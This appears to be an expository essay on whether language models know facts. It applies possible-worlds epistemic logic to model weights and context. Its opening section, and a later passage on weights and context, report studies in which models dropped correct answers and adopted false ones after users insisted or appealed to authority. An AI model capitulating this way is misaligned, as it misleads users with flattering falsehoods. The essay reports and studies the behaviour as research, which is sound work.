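# Whether language models know facts: the possible-worlds account of knowledge applied to AI systems

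## What it means to know a fact, and what a possible world is

Anne Brontë wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*. If someone asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, who wrote the novel and it replies "Anne Brontë", people would naturally say that the model knows who wrote it. Whether they are right depends on what it means to know a fact. According to the possible-worlds account, which comes from philosophical logic, a subject knows that a statement is true when it is true in every possibility consistent with the subject's information.

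A correct reply does not by itself show that the model knows the fact, because it may be a guess. A model that had only the surname Brontë and picked one of the three sisters' first names at random would be right about a third of the time.

A model may also give a correct answer only because the prompt supplied it. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, put factual questions to small open models and kept only those that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then added up to four turns in which the user insisted on a particular false answer, ending with an appeal to authority. Meta's Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B switched to the false answer on 300 of its 313 questions. The larger Qwen 3.5 9B did so on 159 of 287, so the tendency varies a good deal between models. Other studies cited in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also found that confident wording or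 a claim of authority makes models more likely to agree. A model that repeats a wrong answer because the user supplied it would presumably repeat a right one for the same reason.

A correct answer may also depend on one familiar wording of the question. In *ObfusQAte*, Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025) reworded trivia questions in a roundabout way without changing the answers. For example, they described the inventor of the telephone as the person who gave the world the ability to converse across long distances. GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, correctly answered 68% of the plain questions, 46% of the roundabout ones, and 26% when the roundabout questions also mentioned plausible wrong answers. The reworded questions are riddles, and a model can fail a riddle about a fact it has. But the drop is large enough that one correct answer to a plain question is weak evidence that the model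 knows the fact.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Knowing that Anne Brontë wrote the novel means knowing a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and is either true or false. Knowing French is a skill, which a speaker can exercise well or badly but which isn't itself true or false.

"Knowing who" is also a kind of knowing facts. To know who wrote a novel is to know of a particular person that they wrote it. With K for "the subject knows that", this is ∃x K(x wrote it). It is stronger than K∃x(x wrote it), which requires only knowing that someone wrote the novel. *A Model for Knowledge*, a textbook chapter on the logic of knowledge, treats "Alice knows the governors of all states" in the same way.

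Some logicians think that know-how also reduces to knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) reports a proposal by Yanjing Wang that knowing how to do something means knowing that a particular method is a way to do it. Even if this proposal works, the distinction between know-how and knowledge of facts matters for language models, because training primarily develops a skill, which is continuing text. A model may write very plausible paragraphs about Victorian fiction, but this doesn't settle whether it knows any given fact about who wrote which book.

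### Justified true belief

On the traditional analysis, a subject S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, used two short cases to show that these three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge.

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he plainly does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and his evidence was about the coins in Jones's.

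Something similar could happen with a language model. Suppose its training text confused *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall* with *Agnes Grey*, Anne Brontë's other novel, and the model names Anne Brontë as the author of *The Tenant* only because of this confusion. The answer is correct, but the model would have given it even if someone else had written *The Tenant*.

Models may also fail to meet the other two conditions, belief and justification. Whether a model believes anything is disputed. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) credits models with a kind of "animal knowledge", which is reliable but unreflective, and argues that they have no access to the reasons why the information they transmit is well founded. On a strict reading of the justification condition, this would mean that models don't know facts. The possible-worlds definition mentions neither belief nor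 justification, which is part of the appeal of applying it to machines.

### Propositions as sets of worlds

A possible world is a way things could be, specified in every detail. The account models a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, "Anne Brontë wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*" is the set of all worlds in which she wrote it, however much they differ otherwise. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to language models by mapping their outputs to propositions about a space of worlds.

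The same words can express several propositions, so mapping words to propositions needs some care. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model with a lookup system. Asked "Who is the author of Rage?", the model answered Bob Woodward, but the answer key listed Jonathan Kellerman. Both men wrote a book with that title. Until someone says which book the question is about, there is no proposition for the model to know or fail to know.

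Now let E be the set of open possibilities, the worlds that the subject's information does not rule out. The definition is then short:

S knows that p if and only if E ⊆ p.

In words, every world in E is also in p. *A Model for Knowledge* presents the version that economists and game theorists use, which has exactly this form. The smaller E is, the more the subject knows.

Suppose a reader is sure that one of the Brontë sisters wrote the novel and knows the outline of their lives, but does not know which sister wrote it. Three worlds matter: w1, where Charlotte wrote it, w2, where Emily did, and w3, where Anne did. (Each stands for many complete worlds that differ in ways irrelevant here.) The proposition that Anne wrote it is p = {w3}. At the start E = {w1, w2, w3}, which is not a subset of p, so the reader does not know that p.

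The reader then learns from a reliable source that the author never married. Charlotte married in 1854, so w1 is ruled out and E = {w2, w3}. The reader now knows that Charlotte did not write the book, since this is true in both remaining worlds. But a reader who said "Anne" at this stage would be right and still guessing, because w2 is still possible. The reader next learns that the author was alive in January 1849, a month after Emily died. That leaves E = {w3}, which is a subset of p, so the reader now knows that Anne wrote the novel, although they could have given the same answer at all three stages.

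The clues had to be true for the reader to know who wrote the book. If the reader had accepted a false report that the author later married, only w1 would have remained, and by the definition the reader would have known that Charlotte wrote the book. The account therefore requires that E always include the actual world. Information that rules out the actual world is misinformation, and a set of worlds based on it represents what someone believes, which can be false.

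The definition correctly implies that Smith does not know his conclusion. His evidence does not exclude a world in which he gets the job himself and has nine coins in his pocket, so E contains a world where his conclusion is false. But the same reasoning applies to ordinary knowledge. A company president's word never strictly excludes a change of plan, and a library catalogue never strictly excludes a misprint. If every such world counts, hardly anyone knows who wrote anything, so the account has to specify which possibilities a subject may properly ignore. A second problem is that the subject, by definition, knows whatever is true throughout E, and therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however remote.

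Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, distinguishes ways things might have been from ways things might be, for all someone knows, which raises the question of which kind of possibility E contains. His example is Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for the planet Venus. On the usual understanding, there is no possible world in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus, yet a person may not know that they are the same planet. Pen names raise the same problem. Acton Bell is Anne Brontë, so on that understanding "Acton Bell wrote it" and "Anne Brontë wrote it" are true in exactly the same worlds, and knowing one would mean knowing the other. But a model might well answer correctly with one name and fail with the other. Chalmers's solution is to build the space from scenarios, which are maximally specific ways things might be, and some scenarios treat the two names as belonging to two people.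 Ordinary possible worlds are enough as long as each candidate goes by only one name.

### Hintikka's accessibility relation

The possibilities that a subject's information leaves open, treated so far as a single set E, depend on the world the subject is in, since in a different world the subject might have read a different catalogue. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built this dependence into the theory in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the founding text of modern epistemic logic. In today's notation, wRw′ means that the subject's information in world w does not rule out world w′. Logicians then call w′ accessible from w. The open possibilities at w are E(w) = {w′ : wRw′}, and at w, S knows that p if and only if E(w) ⊆ p.

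Hintikka's 1962 book used the term "model sets" rather than "possible worlds". A model set is a set of sentences that cannot contain both a sentence and its negation but may contain neither, so it can describe a world partially. Hintikka later preferred "scenarios", and he called philosophers' habit of saying "possible worlds" a symptom of "intellectual megalomania", as Jago (2006) recounts in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*.

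The relation R makes "S knows that p" a proposition too, true in some worlds and false in others, so we can ask whether S knows that S knows that p. The answer depends on the structure of R.

If R is reflexive, every world is accessible from itself. The actual world then belongs to E, so anything true in every world in E is actually true. Only truths can therefore be known, a principle called factivity.

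Suppose that the accessibility relation R is transitive and that, at world w, S knows that p. If w′ is accessible from w, then every world accessible from w′ is also accessible from w, so p is true in all of them and S knows that p at w′. This holds for every w′ accessible from w, so at w, S knows that it knows that p.

Symmetry means that if w′ is accessible from w, then w is accessible from w′. By itself, it implies only that if p is true, S knows that p is compatible with its information. Together with transitivity, it implies that if S does not know that p, S knows that it does not know. Suppose S does not know that p at w. Then p is false at some world u accessible from w. If w′ is any world accessible from w, then w is accessible from w′ by symmetry, so u is accessible from w′ by transitivity. S therefore does not know that p at any world accessible from w, which means that at w, S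 knows that it does not know that p.

If R is not transitive, someone can know a fact without knowing that they know it. Suppose that a reader can date a novel only to within a year, and consider three worlds, in which the book appeared in 1847, 1848 and 1849. Each world is accessible from itself and from its neighbours, so R is reflexive and symmetric, but 1849 is not accessible from 1847. Let p be "the book appeared before 1849". In the 1847 world, the reader leaves open only 1847 and 1848, and so knows that p. In the 1848 world, the reader also leaves open 1849, and so does not know that p. Because 1848 is open to the reader in 1847, that reader does not know that they know that p. Similarly, the reader in 1848 cannot tell that they do not know that p, because they leave open 1847, where they would know it.

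Computer scientists often assume that R is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. It has all three properties automatically if the subject's information is definite, such as the card a player holds, and two worlds are accessible from each other whenever that information is the same in both. According to the textbook chapter *Epistemic logic* (2009), Hintikka's own system was S4, which keeps reflexivity and transitivity but drops symmetry. One reason to drop symmetry is deception. Suppose that in one world a forged document names Anne as the author of a book that Charlotte wrote, while in another the document is genuine and Anne wrote the book. A reader deceived by the forgery cannot rule out the second world. But if readers in the second world know that Anne is the author, they can rule out the first. The second world is then accessible from the first but not the other way round, and the deceived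 reader lacks knowledge without being in a position to find that out. A language model that fluently returns the wrong author looks more like this reader than like the card player.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the accessible worlds in two ways, as those compatible with what the subject knows and as those compatible with the information the subject has. The first description makes the definition circular, and so unusable as a test, because it explains knowledge in terms of what the subject knows. The second avoids this if someone can say what the information is without mentioning knowledge. That is hard to do for a person, but a language model at least has parts that one can list.

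### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Its context is the text it is processing, which includes any instructions from the developer, the conversation so far, and any documents a user or search tool has added. Facts about novels can enter through the weights, from text used in training, or through the context, from a page pasted into the conversation.

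The model uses its weights and the context to compute, layer by layer, a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. It uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The author of the novel was", the token "Anne" might receive 0.9 and "Emily" 0.02. These are probabilities of words. "Acton" and "the" also receive some probability, though neither implies a different author than "Anne" does.

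Sampling turns probabilities into text. The program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, while at higher settings the same model can name Anne on one run and Emily on the next.

Dutta and colleagues ran their local models at temperature zero, so random sampling does not explain the changed answers. They also took 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B had adopted a false answer and asked it the same final question after different histories, without changing its weights. The model answered correctly in 16 cases when the context included the whole conversation, and in 42 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment came before the final question. For the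 Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test, the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

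## Which state of the machine is supposed to know

The formula E ⊆ p takes the subject's information as given. To apply it to a machine, we have to specify which part of the machine has the information and what it means for that part to have it. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two answers from AI research. The first is that the information is in sentences stored in the machine, and the second is that it lies in how the machine's state varies with its surroundings.

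### Stored sentences and correlated states

On the older view, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence of a formal language that expresses the fact, or stores other sentences that logically imply it. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) describes a plan for such a program. The program would store sentences such as has(Monkey, Bananas, s), which means that the monkey has the bananas in situation s, along with rules about how the world behaves and a statement of the program's goals. It would then search for a course of action that it could prove would reach a goal. An engineer could find out what the program knew by reading the sentences and working out what followed from them.

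No entry in a language model's weights file corresponds to the sentence "Anne Brontë wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*". The context does contain sentences, but they are in ordinary language and some are questions or falsehoods, so storing a sentence there can't be enough for knowing what it expresses.

Rosenschein's alternative is the situated-automata approach. In mathematics, an automaton is a machine that moves between states according to fixed rules. The researcher uses logic to describe the machine, but the machine doesn't have to contain any. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990) defined the central notion in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*. In a given state of the world, a variable x in the machine carries the information that p if p is true in every state of the world where x has the same value as in the given state.

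The overview *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994) quotes an example from Kaelbling. A programmer tells a compiler that an input bit is on whenever it is raining, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The compiler uses these facts to build a small circuit whose output bit is on only if the ground is wet. The output bit carries the information that the ground is wet because it is never on when the ground is dry, even though the circuit contains no sentence about rain or ground.

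Speed was one reason for building machines this way. Rosenschein pointed out in a 1989 paper, reprinted in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990), that a robot often doesn't have time to derive facts from a database while the world changes around it. Rosenschein also observed that a single value can carry infinitely many propositions without the machine having to store any of them separately, since whatever follows from p is true whenever p is.

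### Local states, global states and runs

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, turned this idea into a general definition. They consider a machine made of several components in some environment. A component's local state is its total condition at a given time. A global state consists of the state of the environment and the local states of all n components, written s = ⟨e, l₁, …, lₙ⟩. Component i knows that p in global state s if and only if p is true in every global state of the system in which i has the same local state as in s.

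A run is one complete way things could unfold, and it assigns a global state to each moment. Fagin and colleagues identify a system with a set of runs, so a global state is "of the system" if it occurs at some moment in one of those runs. The set E of open possibilities then contains every moment, in any of the runs, at which the component has the same local state as it has now.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives an example in which what an agent knows depends on which runs the system includes, even when the agents and the message are the same. Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and it reaches him at time 2. If the system includes runs in which messages go missing, Alice doesn't know at time 2 that Bob has the message, because her local state would be the same if it had been lost. If every message in every run arrives in exactly one step, she does know.

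One world is now accessible from another when the machine has the same local state in both, so the relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, like the card player's. Logicians call the resulting logic S5. Its principles hold without controversy for knowledge defined by local states, although, as Fagin and colleagues remark, philosophers have disputed some of them for people, such as the principles that a subject knows every consequence of what it knows and that when it does not know something, it knows that it does not.

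Hintikka's weaker logic could treat the two readers of a genuine and a forged document differently. But under the 1986 definition, if the documents look alike and leave both readers in the same local state, neither reader knows who wrote the book. Anyone who thinks the reader with the genuine document does know has to argue that none of the runs includes the forgery.

Fagin and colleagues call this kind of knowledge external. A designer ascribes it to a component in order to reason about the whole machine, and the component need not be able to answer any question based on it. Read externally, the principle that a component knows what it does not know means only that a component that lacks some knowledge lacks it whenever it is in the same local state. The principle can therefore hold even for a language model that confidently names the wrong author, though the model may have no way of reporting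 that it lacks the knowledge.

### An example with three possible authors

Fagin and colleagues had sensors, robots and networks of processors in mind. Applying their definition to a language model requires choices that they did not make. The environment has to include who wrote each novel and what the training text, or corpus, contains. A run might begin with someone writing a novel. Other people then write about it, a developer collects some of what they wrote and trains a model on it, and users ask the model questions.

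Suppose that Adams, Baker and Clark are the only people who could have written a certain novel, and that the corpus names exactly one of them as its author. There are then nine possible worlds, each a pair with the real author first and the author named in the corpus second. Suppose also that training leaves the model in one of three states, depending only on whom the corpus names. In the actual world, Adams wrote the novel and the corpus names Adams, so the model is in the state "names Adams". When asked who wrote the novel, it answers "Adams".

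If all nine pairs can occur, the state "names Adams" is compatible with three of them: (Adams, Adams), (Baker, Adams) and (Clark, Adams). Each of the three candidates is the author in one of these worlds, so the state rules out none of them. The model knows which name is in the corpus but nothing about who wrote the book.

If the corpus is always right, only (Adams, Adams), (Baker, Baker) and (Clark, Clark) can occur. The state "names Adams" is then compatible only with (Adams, Adams), so the model knows that Adams wrote the novel.

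If we add to these three pairs a possible error, in which Clark is the author but the corpus names Adams, the state "names Adams" leaves open both (Adams, Adams) and (Clark, Adams). The model then knows only one thing about the authorship, that Baker is not the author, since this is true in both worlds. It doesn't know that Adams is the author, although its answer is correct.

| Pairs that can occur | What the state "names Adams" tells about the author | "names Baker" | "names Clark" |
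|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Only the three correct pairs | It is Adams | It is Baker | It is Clark |
| The three correct pairs and (Clark, Adams) | It is not Baker | It is Baker | It is Clark |

The bottom row shows that a model that could be wrong in one state can still have knowledge in another. The corpus names Clark only if Clark wrote the book, so a model in the state "names Clark" knows who the author is. Whether a model knows a given answer depends on whether it could have ended up in the same state when that answer was false, and an overall error rate doesn't settle this.

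Training can also lose information that the corpus contained. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that a function often maps different inputs to the same output, which then carries only the information that one input or the other occurred. They describe this as a form of forgetting. Suppose a small model ended up in the same state whether the corpus named Adams or Baker as the author. Even if the corpus were never wrong, the model would know only that the author was not Clark. A better corpus would not help it, but a larger model trained on the same text might know the answer.

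### Weights, context and search tools

In the example, the model's state was what training had left behind, which in a real model means the weights. The weights are a natural choice for a general claim such as "this model knows who wrote the novel", because they are the same in every conversation. Moses's rule of thumb, however, is that a local state should consist of the local information an agent may use when deciding what to do. A language model computes each token from both its weights and its context, so by this rule its local state includes both.

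Moses also proves a theorem that supports including the context. If an agent's local state determines whether it performs an action, and in every run it performs the action only when p is true, then it performs the action only when it knows that p. If it performed the action without knowing that p, there would be another moment, in the same run or a different one, at which it had the same local state and p was false. Since the local state determines the action, the agent would perform it at that moment too, which contradicts the assumption that it does so only when p is true.

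For a language model at temperature zero, the weights and the context together determine the answer. If the model prints "Adams" only when Adams is the author, in every run, then by the theorem it knows that Adams is the author whenever it prints the name. If the weights alone are the local state, the theorem doesn't apply, since the same weights can produce "Adams" after one prompt and "Clark" after another. At higher temperatures, the local state would also have to include the random numbers used in sampling.

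Rosenschein's 1989 paper gives a rule for combining parts. Two parts taken together leave open exactly those possibilities that each of them leaves open separately:

E(weights, context) = E(weights) ∩ E(context).

In the system with one possible error, the weights leave open Adams and Clark. Suppose a user pastes in a library record showing that Clark did not write the novel, and that such records are correct in every run. The record by itself leaves open Adams and Baker. The weights and the context together leave open only Adams, so the model in this conversation knows who wrote the book, although neither the weights nor the record would have been enough alone.

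The same rule implies that nothing a user types can remove information in the weights. Suppose the weights rule out everyone but Adams as the novel's author, and a user insists on Clark until the model answers "Clark". The weights and context together still rule out Clark, so by the definition the model knows that Adams wrote the novel even while giving that answer.

This sounds wrong if the question is whether to rely on the model's reply. But the experiment by Dutta and colleagues gives it some support as a description of where the information is. Llama usually returned to the correct answer once the user's argument was no longer in its context, so in most cases the argument had evidently not destroyed whatever produced that answer.

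A model can still lose knowledge. Fagin and colleagues call knowledge cumulative if a component's local state always preserves the history of its past states, and they note that this generally takes unlimited memory. A model's context has a maximum length. If a program drops the oldest text to make room, the library record may disappear, leaving the model in a state it could also have reached without receiving the record. Unless the rest of the conversation preserves what the record showed, the model no longer knows that Clark is ruled out.

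A third candidate for the local state is the model together with its search tools and the pages they can reach. Fagin and colleagues define a group's implicit knowledge as what someone with all its members' information could infer. *A Model for Knowledge* calls this distributed knowledge and computes it the same way, by intersecting the members' sets of open possibilities. By this standard, the combined system knows who wrote the novel as soon as the search index contains a page that is correct in every run, even if nobody ever searches for it.

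Counting the whole search index as part of the model credits the model with knowledge too early. Moses describes a cash machine that has lost its connection to the bank. The machine may pay out only to customers in credit, so it has to refuse Alice, even though the bank's records show that she has plenty of money in her account. A language model that has not yet run a search, or whose search has failed, is in the same position. Once a search returns a page, the text of the page becomes part of the context. The weights and context then carry the information, so there is no need to count the whole index as part of the model.

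McCarthy and Hayes give a reason for drawing the boundary there, in a discussion of what a part of a system can do or cause. They imagine two Martians looking at a room full of people. One divides the scene into persons, while the other treats all the heads as one unit and all the bodies as another. McCarthy and Hayes thought the division into persons was better because each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and continues to do so after everyone leaves the room. By the same reasoning, the weights and context belong together because they interact at every token, while a search index is separate because it exchanges only a few lines of text with the model now and then and works just as well for other models.

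So the weights together with the context seem best for judging a particular reply, and the weights alone seem best for judging what a model knows in general. A company that advertises a chatbot with search is making a claim about the combined system, which can be true even if the model itself knows very little.

### Whether carrying information is enough for knowing

The definition may be too broad. A language model's output layer, its last set of weights, turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. If an engineer deleted this layer, the model couldn't produce a word. But if the remaining weights still differed depending on whom the corpus named as the author, they would carry the same information about the author as before. The definition would therefore still count the model as knowing who wrote the novel, and it would count a printout of the weights locked in a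 drawer as knowing it too.

Moses accepts consequences of this kind and gives the example of a bedside lamp whose switch, when in the "off" position, knows that the lamp is not lit. The definition does not require the knower to compute anything, although Moses adds that in most cases people will ascribe knowledge to things that can act.

The size of real models makes the difficulty worse. The model in the example had three possible states, but a real one has billions of weights, and each piece of training text may shift many of them slightly. Two corpora that differ in a single misprint would often produce weights that differ in a late decimal place. If the local state is the exact list of weights, the model may then know about the misprint, even though no prompt would reveal it.

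One answer to the objection distinguishes having information from being able to use it. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* separates implicit knowledge, which is knowledge by the possible-worlds definition, from explicit knowledge, which the agent can compute. It credits the idea of algorithmic knowledge in changing systems to Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994). The agent has an algorithm that takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and it knows the statement explicitly if the algorithm returns "Yes". An algorithm could return "Yes" to everything, so it also has to be sound. According to *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, a sound algorithm returns "Yes" only when the statement is true in every open possibility, and "No" only when it is false in at least one.

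In a language model, the natural candidate for the algorithm is the computation that leads from a question to a printed answer. A model without its output layer gives no answer, so it has no explicit knowledge, and neither does the printout. Explicit knowledge also requires the answer to be sound, which means that the model's information must support it. Suppose an intact model in the state "names Adams" answers "Yes" when asked whether Adams wrote the novel. This answer is sound if the corpus is always right, but not if the corpus might name Adams when Clark is the author.

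This leaves open which algorithms belong to the model. An engineer might attach a new output layer and train it to read the author's name from the hidden states. If it succeeds, the model may have known the name all along and only lost the ability to express it. Or the new layer may have worked out the name itself, as a codebreaker deciphers a message that its carrier could not read. Researchers who measure hidden states face this question constantly.

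The objection shows that carrying information isn't enough for knowing in the ordinary sense, but not that a model could know without it. A model that would be in the same state whoever had written the novel doesn't know who wrote it, however fluently it answers. Fagin and colleagues could accept all this, since they proposed their definition as a tool for designers, not as an account of what a machine can tell anyone.

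### Who decides which runs are possible

The other objection is that the verdict depends on the analyst. In the example, changing only the list of possible pairs took the model from knowing nothing about the author to knowing exactly who it was.

Moses treats this dependence as a normal feature of engineering. In another of the paper's examples, four agents stand in a line, each with a number, and Agent 1 has to print the largest. Agent 1's own number is 75, and its neighbour sends it the number 100. If every agent passes along the larger of its own number and the one it has received, Agent 1 knows that the largest number is 100. If the neighbour sent only its own number, Agent 1 doesn't know, because there might be a 150 further down the line. Even all four numbers would not be enough if there might be a fifth agent. Which case holds depends on the network and the rules its agents follow,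 and the engineer who wrote the rules can look it up.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein likewise note that a signal carries more information the more tightly the rest of the system is constrained. A robot's designers impose many of these constraints, but nobody designed the connection between novelists and the web pages that name them. An enthusiast can admit only the runs in which the corpus is right, and a sceptic can admit all nine pairs. Both would be applying the definition correctly but would reach opposite conclusions about the same weights.

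McCarthy and Hayes met a similar problem with belief. They tentatively proposed describing a machine's beliefs with a rule that assigns propositions to its states, but saw that someone could easily make up a rule to fit any single proposition. They concluded that a single ascription means nothing by itself and that people have to judge the whole system of ascriptions together. They suggested asking, for example, whether the beliefs are consistent and correct, and whether new ones arise from observation.

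The same discipline helps with runs. If an analyst rules out the error about Clark because editors check encyclopaedia articles, that reason applies to other books too. The analyst then has to accept that the model may not know who wrote an obscure novel mentioned only on an unchecked fan page, even if it names the right person. This prevents people from choosing the runs afresh for each verdict, but they still have to decide how reliable a source must be before they can rule out its errors.

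Another response is to replace possibility with probability. If the corpus is right about authors 99 times in 100, one might say that the state "names Adams" makes it 99% likely that Adams wrote the novel. Rosenschein and Michal Irani developed a probabilistic version of the situated-automata theory, which Rosenschein and Kaelbling's 1990 report describes, and found that the simple rule for combining parts no longer holds. A proposition can be very probable given one component's state but very improbable given the states of the others. For example, the weights might make Adams 99% likely, while the weights together with a page from the publisher's accounts make Clark far more likely.

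Rosenschein and Irani dealt with this by having the designer assert limits that a probability would stay within as more of the machine's state was considered. That again requires a designer who knows enough to assert them. Someone must also still say how probable the errors in a corpus are, which is no easier than saying which are possible.

The verdict therefore depends on which runs the analyst includes, but it isn't a matter of taste. Evidence about how people came to write the text in a corpus helps show whether the corpus could have named the wrong author. That evidence will rarely rule out every error, though, so the analyst still needs a reason to exclude runs with the remaining errors.

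## Which possibilities may be left out of account

A sceptic will say that no reason is good enough to leave a possible error out of account. Forgers might have fooled every bibliographer who wrote about Adams's novel, and might also have tampered with the publisher's archive. On this view, a scholar who has spent years in the archive is in no better position than the model.

*Elusive Knowledge* (Lewis 1996) describes a choice between two unattractive views, fallibilism and scepticism. It sounds contradictory to say that someone knows a fact but has not eliminated every possibility of being wrong about it, so knowledge seems to be infallible. Yet people can find uneliminated possibilities of error everywhere once they look for them. Fallibilists accept the odd-sounding sentence and say that people can know things despite such possibilities, while sceptics conclude that people know next to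 nothing. Lewis thought fallibilism was the less mad of the two but hoped to avoid both.

One way out keeps the definition and shortens the list of worlds. Let A be the set of possibilities that nobody may properly ignore in judging whether S knows that p. Then

S knows that p if and only if E ∩ A ⊆ p.

For S to know p, p has to be true in every world that S's information leaves open, except those that people may properly ignore. A is the set of worlds that they may not ignore. If A contains every world, this definition is the same as the old one, but if A contains only the actual world, S knows every truth. How much S knows therefore depends on how we choose A.

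### Zebras, painted mules and false barns

In *Epistemic Operators*, Dretske (1970) imagines a parent at the zoo who tells a child that the striped animals in a pen are zebras. The parent knows what zebras look like, and the pen is labeled "Zebras". But cleverly painted mules would look the same, and the parent has not checked for paint. According to Dretske, the parent knows that the animals are zebras but doesn't know that they are not painted mules.

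Dretske argues that to know something is to know it as opposed to certain relevant alternatives. An alternative is relevant if it might have come about in the existing circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not. If the pen didn't hold zebras, it might hold antelopes, which the parent can tell from zebras by looking. Nobody at an ordinary zoo would have painted a mule to look like a zebra, so the parent can know the animals are zebras without ruling that out.

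Emphasis can change which alternatives the evidence must rule out. Knowing that *Lefty* killed Otto takes evidence that it wasn't George or Mike, while knowing that Lefty *killed* Otto takes evidence that Otto is dead and not just injured. Similarly, a model might be able to tell that Adams rather than Baker wrote a novel, but not that Adams wrote it rather than translated it. A question that offers three names to choose from tests only whether the model can rule out the other names.

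Dretske's view requires him to reject closure, the principle that a subject who knows something also knows what follows from it. On his view, the parent knows that the animals are zebras but not that they aren't painted mules, despite being well aware that no zebra is a painted mule. Dretske defends this result by comparing knowledge with explanation. Brenda's being full can explain why she didn't order dessert, but it doesn't explain why she didn't order dessert and throw it at the waiter, even though the second fact follows from the first. Many philosophers still find his verdict on the zoo case hard to believe. Stine (1976) takes a less radical view of the case, on which the painted mule is not normally a relevant hypothesis, so the parent needs no evidence against it.

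It is hard to say in general when an alternative is relevant, and Dretske conceded in a footnote that the definition was not very illuminating. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, showed that relevance can depend on surroundings the subject knows nothing about. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn. Ordinarily he would know that it is one. But suppose the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road, and Henry is unaware of this. He happens to be looking at a real barn, but most philosophers who discuss the case have concluded that he doesn't know it is one.

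A model trained on a corpus full of misattributed books is in Henry's position with regard to a book that the corpus attributes correctly. It is less clear how much this comparison shows, because *Saving Safety from Counterexamples* (Grundmann 2020) cites a 2016 experimental study suggesting that most expert epistemologists do not share the textbook verdict on Henry.

### Lewis's rules for ignoring

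Lewis's definition of knowledge is infallibilist with one exception. S knows that p if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, "except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring". Here "we" means the people discussing S's knowledge, so detectives can truly say that a suspect already knew about a threat of blackmail when he bought the gun, even if the suspect is a professional sceptic who ignores hardly any possibilities.

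A possibility remains uneliminated if the subject's entire perceptual experience and memory would be the same in it as they actually are. An experience eliminates the worlds in which the subject does not have it, whatever it depicts. Seeming to see a barn, for example, does not eliminate a world just because that world has no barns.

Several rules determine which possibilities people may ignore. The Rule of Actuality forbids them from ever ignoring the way things actually are for the subject, so only truths can be known. The Rule of Belief forbids them from ignoring a possibility that the subject believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree. The Rule of Resemblance forbids them from ignoring a possibility that saliently resembles one they must consider under another rule.

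Lewis uses resemblance to handle Gettier cases. In one such case, a clock stopped weeks ago at 4:39, and someone happens to look at it at 4:39. They have a true belief about the time but don't know it, because they have not eliminated the possibility that they are looking at 4:22 and seeing the same thing. That possibility can't be left out of account because it resembles actuality perfectly as far as the clock goes.

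The rule needs an exception, which Lewis admitted was ad hoc, for resemblance in the subject's evidence. Every uneliminated world resembles the actual one in this respect, so without the exception a world run by a deceiving demon could not be left out of account.

The remaining rules mostly permit presuppositions. People may presuppose that perception, memory and testimony are working properly in the case at hand, that a sample is representative, and that the best explanation of the evidence is the true one. They may also presuppose what everyone around them takes for granted. All these permissions lapse easily. The one for testimony matters most for a language model, because so much of its information comes from what people wrote.

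In *Lewis on Iterated Knowledge*, Salow translates the account into a relation between worlds. For a subject in world w, the set A(w) contains w itself, the worlds compatible with what the subject believes, the worlds the speakers have in mind, and every world that saliently resembles one of these. A world is accessible from w if it is in both E(w) and A(w). Salow shows why A has to vary with w. If the speakers settled on one fixed list, a subject in a world off the list could "know" something false there. An analyst can make the same mistake by drawing up a single list of possible runs for a model.

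The translation also restores the distinction between the reader of a genuine document and the reader of a perfect forgery, which the local-state definition erased. Suppose both trust their documents, nobody is thinking about forgery, and the two worlds do not saliently resemble each other. Then the reader with the genuine document knows who wrote the book, while the deceived reader doesn't know and can't tell that they don't.

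Under the Rule of Attention, Lewis's most disputed rule, speakers who attend to a possibility are not ignoring it, and so cannot be properly ignoring it. If someone mentions a demon who makes people hallucinate hands, the others can no longer truly say "I know that I have hands" until they stop attending to that possibility. Lewis also uses this rule to reply to Dretske that closure holds as long as the context stays the same. It seems to fail only because mentioning painted mules or demons changes what "know" requires partway through the argument.

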